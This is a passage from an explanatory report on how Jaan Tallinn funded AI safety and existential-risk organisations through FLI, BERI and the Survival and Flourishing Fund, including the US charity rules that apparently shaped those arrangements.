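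FLI thanked Tallinn again in its annual reports for 2016, 2017 and 2018 but never said how much he gave. The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) lists four donors who gave at least $100,000 that year and eight who gave at least $5,000. FLI's thanks name eight donors, and the first four are Musk, Open Philanthropy, BERI and Tallinn. Open Philanthropy's list of grants shows $100,000 for 2017, just enough to put it in the top group. If FLI named its largest donors first, which is only a guess, Tallinn gave at least $100,000 in 2017, not counting anything that reached FLI through BERI.

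Tallinn has also sat on FLI's board since it began. FLI's *Finances* states that no donor except Tallinn influences the institute's positions.

### The eleven organisations

Popular Science did not list the 11 AI safety organisations it counted in 2018, but public sources point to nine candidates.

| Recipient | What is known of his giving |
|---|---|
| MIRI | More than $600,000 by late 2018 |
| FHI | More than $310,000 by late 2018 |
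| CSER | Close to $200,000 at its founding |
| FLI | The 2015 conference and later gifts, amounts unpublished |
| BERI | Gifts by 2018 |
| OpenAI | Early backing, amount unpublished |
| CFAR | Probably a little of the 2012 matching money |
| Lifeboat Foundation | One of its ten largest donors since 2007, amount unpublished |
| A project in Berkeley | Funding shortly before mid-2018, name and amount unpublished |

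The first five are fairly certain. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and Fortune (2020) called Tallinn an early backer without saying how much he gave or when. The Lifeboat Foundation covers many kinds of risk, so the magazine may not have counted it as an AI safety group. In 2018, Tallinn said the Berkeley project was meant to reconcile competing ideas about how AI might develop. Even if all nine belong on the list, at least two of the 11 are missing.

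### The objection about present harms

Some people in the AI field thought that money and attention of this kind were going to the wrong problem. They pointed out that white men designed most algorithms, or that the data behind them favoured white men, and that this was already doing harm. Terah Lyons ran the Partnership on AI, an association whose members included several of the institutes Tallinn supported. Lyons told Popular Science that people risked building "a world that we don't want to live in" if they did not deal with such problems soon.

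Lyons also conceded that the two agendas overlap. Some present problems, such as removing bias from algorithms, are early forms of problems that superintelligent AI might pose. A company that cannot get a hiring program to treat applicants fairly, for example, is unlikely to do better with a far more capable system.

Tallinn was not convinced, and answered that superintelligent AI poses its own threats. He expected a stark change once AI systems could develop technology themselves, and he doubted that work on today's systems would carry over, though he allowed that some of it might. At a dinner in Cambridge he told another guest more bluntly, "I am not interested in near-term risks."

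The objection is weak as a complaint about Tallinn's own money. He gave because he feared extinction, and there is little reason to think he would otherwise have funded research on biased algorithms. It is stronger as a complaint about attention, because a conference that attracts leading researchers and a famous donor can change what a field works on.

The grants that followed the Puerto Rico conference offer some evidence for both Lyons's critics and supporters. In 2015 FLI funded projects on autonomous weapons, legal liability, the economic effects of AI and systems that explain their decisions, all of which matter well before anyone builds a superintelligence. None of the 37 project titles mentions bias or discrimination. But by 2017 one of the grant winners, David Parkes of Harvard, had co-written a paper on fairness in algorithms that learn by trial and error, which is the kind of overlap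 Lyons had in mind.

FLI then narrowed its grant-making, reserving the second round for work on AGI because it considered near-term safety research more firmly established by then. It was still campaigning against autonomous weapons. Musk paid for this round too, and the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) records $2 million for 10 projects. Lyons's objection applies better to this round than to the first.

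## Why did the money move through BERI, and how did that lead to SFF?

Up to 2017, Tallinn's known gifts mostly went directly to the groups doing the work. In December 2017 he gave about $5 million to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity less than a year old that passed much of it on to others. The gift was roughly eight times what he gave MIRI between 2009 and late 2018.

### Getting around university bureaucracy

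Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had co-founded CFAR and worked at MIRI, founded BERI in February 2017. He had a full-time research job, so he ran BERI as a volunteer and wanted to spend at most one day a week on it. Universities are slow to hire people and buy services, so BERI was meant mainly to do both for researchers who worked on existential risk, rather than to make grants.

BERI's first client was the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. In its 2017 funding proposal, BERI gave two examples of its work. University staff were not available for a workshop that CHAI had arranged at short notice and outside working hours, so BERI hired an event coordinator. BERI also paid a web developer to take over CHAI's website from an incoming PhD student, and the developer usually made changes the same day. BERI could also try out contractors on small jobs,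 typically for two months, before giving them larger ones.

Critch first asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $50,000. The fund pools donations from effective altruists, people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. According to the fund's *March 2017* (2017), its manager gave BERI all the money the fund had, $14,838.02. The EA Giving Group and a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which a donor recommends grants) supplied the rest. The manager knew Critch, trusted him to make the idea work, and did little to check whether anyone else would have funded it.

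The first large grant came in July. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017) records $403,890 for BERI's core staff and its work with CHAI, and explains that academic institutions often find it hard to spend money flexibly on support services. None of the grant was meant for BERI to give away. The amount is the sum of two items in BERI's proposal: $162,490 for core operations and $241,400 for contractors to help CHAI, both for a year and a half. Open Philanthropy did not fund a third, optional item of $245,810 for additional work.

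### Why Tallinn wanted to give more

Tallinn said in 2018 that he had decided the year before to scale up his giving. He thought it quite likely that the human economy would not survive the arrival of human-level AI. If so, there was no point in having as much money as possible when it became meaningless, and he had to work out how long he had left to spend it. He said he was half joking in putting it this way, and that he might be wrong.

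If there is a 5% chance each year that money becomes worthless, $100 kept for a year is worth $95 on average before any investment return. The investment must earn about 5.3% to make up for the risk. Money for safety research also has to arrive early enough for someone to do the research. So Tallinn had a good reason not to follow Karnofsky's 2012 advice to hold the money back. But an investor who expects much higher returns could do better by waiting, and a small field can use only a limited amount of money at once.

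The argument also doesn't explain why he scaled up his giving in 2017. In 2011 he had already put the chance of AGI within two decades at 10% or more, so he could have reasoned the same way then. He may have given more because he had become much richer. Bitcoin rose from about $1,000 to almost $20,000 during 2017, and by 2020 Tallinn held most of his wealth in cryptocurrency. How much he held in 2017 is not known, so this is only a guess.

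As Tallinn gave more, there was more work in looking into applicants, agreeing terms and handling paperwork. He asked BERI whether it could "institutionalize" him. Critch joked that since BERI existed to help institutions and Tallinn was like an institution, he qualified.

### Where the money went

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists BERI's known grants to organisations up to March 2018, based on BERI's monthly updates.

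| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | |
| September 2017 | FLI | $100,000 | |
| October 2017 | FLI | $50,000 | |
| November 2017 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | $20,000 | A conference on AI, ethics and society |
| December 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | Year-end fundraiser |
| December 2017 | CFAR | $100,000 | |
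| January 2018 | CFAR | $800,000 | General support, to help it buy a permanent venue |
| February or March 2018 | CFAR | $100,000 | LessWrong 2.0, a new version of the discussion site |
| February or March 2018 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | $5,000 | A symposium on AI and society |

These grants add up to $1,375,000, of which $1 million went to CFAR, an organisation that BERI's own director, Critch, had helped to found. Such ties were hard to avoid in so small a field, and it is useful for a grant-maker to know an organisation from the inside, but they are also a good reason to have outsiders check the decisions.

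BERI made the first four grants, worth $270,000, before Tallinn's December gift. It had only about $50,000 when it applied to Open Philanthropy, whose money was for staff and CHAI, so somebody else must have paid for the grants, probably Tallinn. He had started to scale up his giving that year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which later took over this work, states that his donations funded BERI's programme of grants to organisations.

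BERI's 2017 income is also consistent with an earlier gift from Tallinn. Siviq's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a summary of BERI's tax filings, gives income of $8.28 million for that year. Tallinn's $5 million gift in December, the two early grants to BERI and two other gifts of $100,000 each account for less than $5.7 million, which leaves about $2.6 million from unidentified sources. By July 2022 Tallinn had given BERI more than $7 million, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, an entry on a discussion site for effective altruists. At least $2 million of that was separate from the December gift, and some of it may have arrived earlier in 2017. This doesn't prove that he paid for the September grants to MIRI and FLI, but he fits the evidence better than any other donor.

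BERI also gave money to individuals. In 2018 it opened a grant round with a budget of $750,000 for people who wanted to work on projects related to existential risk. Someone working full time could receive up to $300,000 a year, including at most $150,000 in salary. An anonymous committee of at least three people would choose the recipients, and at least 21% of its members had to come from outside BERI. Tallinn sponsored some of BERI's grants to individuals, though it is not clear that he paid for all of them. Some grants were small, such as the $24,000 that Sarah Spikes reported receiving from BERI in October 2018 for REACH, a community space she managed in Berkeley.

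After March 2018 the public figures are mostly totals. Intellispect's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, another summary of tax filings, reports 18 grants totaling $5.92 million from 2018 to 2022. Impala's *BERKELEY EXISTENTIAL RISK INITIATIVE*, a profile on a site for fundraisers, lists a total of $1.7 million to CFAR over unspecified years, so BERI evidently kept funding CFAR after the first $1 million.

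BERI's yearly accounts show how much it relied on the money it received in 2017. In 2018 and 2019 together, it spent $7.3 million, including on its own staff and services, but took in only $2.5 million. It covered the difference from its reserves, which fell from $7.6 million at the end of 2017 to $2.9 million at the end of 2019.

### Too large a share

By mid-2018 Tallinn could not easily give BERI more money. He said his share of its funding would become too large, and it might help if others joined him. He did not say what set the limit, but he probably meant the public support test, a US tax rule.

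US law treats a charity as a private foundation unless it can show that it is a public charity. It usually does this by drawing at least a third of its support from the public, measured over five years. Gifts from any one donor count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support over those years. Gifts from government bodies and other publicly supported charities generally count in full. The Siviq copy of a 2018 filing by a related charity, the BERI Support Fund, puts BERI in the category that has to pass this test.

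Suppose a charity receives $10 million over five years, with $7 million from one rich donor and $3 million from many people who each give less than $200,000. The 2% limit is $200,000, so only that much of the rich donor's $7 million counts as public support. The charity therefore has $3.2 million in public support, or 32%, and narrowly fails the public support test. Whether another $1 million would help it pass depends on who gives it.

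| | Rich donor | Other donors | Counts as public | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $7 million | $3 million | $3.20 million | 32.0% |
| The rich donor gives $1 million more | $8 million | $3 million | $3.22 million | 29.3% |
| Other donors give $1 million more | $7 million | $4 million | $4.22 million | 38.4% |

If everyone else's gifts count in full, one donor can supply at most about 69% of the total, or $2.19 for every dollar from the others. This fits Tallinn's remark well, because each new donor would have allowed him to give more. But he could also have meant that a charity shouldn't depend so heavily on one person, so the link to the tax rule is an inference.

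A charity that fails the test can become a private foundation, which pays tax on its investment income, must distribute a minimum amount each year, and often needs the tax authority's advance approval for how it makes grants to individuals. BERI had just begun to make such grants. But it was in no immediate danger in 2018, because a new charity does not have to pass the test in its first five years if it can reasonably expect to pass later. An older charity with at least 10% public support can sometimes keep its status by showing other signs that it serves and involves the public.

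Tallinn's $5 million was about 60% of BERI's income in 2017. If he gave the whole $7 million that year, his share was about 85%, over the 69% limit. To keep $7 million within that limit, BERI would have needed about $3.2 million from other people over the five years, all in gifts that counted in full. By July 2022, his share of everything BERI had received had fallen to about 41% on the EA Forum's figures, or about half if SFF's grants to BERI are counted as his.

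### The BERI Support Fund

BERI had already set up a second charity, the BERI Support Fund, in January 2018. Timelines Wiki says its purpose was more oversight of grant-making, but the fund may also have been a way around the limit. It was a "Type I supporting organization", which counts as a public charity because another public charity controls it. BERI could appoint most of the fund's directors, and Critch was its president. Such a fund does not have to pass the public support test itself, so one person can supply nearly all its money, as long as that person doesn't control it.

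In 2018 one donor did that. The fund received $1,533,101 in contributions, all but $300 of it from a single gift of property. The public copy of the tax filing omits the donor's name and doesn't describe the property. It shows that the fund had raised money in Europe, which is consistent with Tallinn being the donor but doesn't prove it.

If the donor was Tallinn, he had found a way to pay for more grants without increasing his share of BERI's own income. The fund was slow to use the money. It looked into possible grants in 2018 but did not complete any, and BERI reported in its 2022 tax filing that it had closed the fund.

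### The hand-off of 2019

In 2019 BERI announced that it planned to stop using Tallinn's donations to make grants to other charities, the part of its work that had grown most because of him. One or more separate teams would take over. Critch would oversee the change and would probably go on advising Tallinn independently. BERI expected Tallinn to keep funding work on existential risk through other grant-makers. It had not yet decided whether to ask him for money for future grants to individuals.

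Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* names SFF as the successor. Critch set up SFF with Tallinn's support. It started with about $2 million from BERI's programme of grants to organisations, so its first money was also Tallinn's. The $2 million was more than a third of the $5.4 million BERI had left at the end of 2018.

In its announcement, as quoted on the EA Forum, BERI did not name a successor or give a reason for the change. The most likely reason is the limit Tallinn had described a year earlier, since any money he gave BERI to pass on still counted as BERI's income. BERI may also have wanted to return to its original work. By 2022 it had closed its grants programme and described its main strategy as providing free services to university research groups.

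SFF's structure supports the first explanation. It keeps a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large public charity with so many other donors that a few million dollars from one person makes little difference to the support test. SFF now calls itself a "virtual fund": it collects and evaluates applications, and donors then decide where to give, so most of the money doesn't have to become SFF's income. This solved the problem much more completely than finding extra donors for BERI would have.

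SFF also spreads the decisions among more people. A changing group of independent assessors recommends the grants, using the S-Process, a method Critch helped develop. The donors' priorities guide the assessors, who can also support applications outside those priorities. Critch's influence therefore continued, but it was less direct than when he ran the charity that made the grants.

SFF now distributes far more money than BERI handled for Tallinn. Its main round in 2026 should give out $63.64 million, more than twice the top of its estimate and nearly 13 times Tallinn's gift of December 2017. The other main donor besides Tallinn is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose fortune also paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. SFF's list of grants suggests that he is providing roughly $29 million. BERI is due to receive $549,000 from the two men for general support, and CFAR, which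 once received most of BERI's known grants, is due to receive $5,000.
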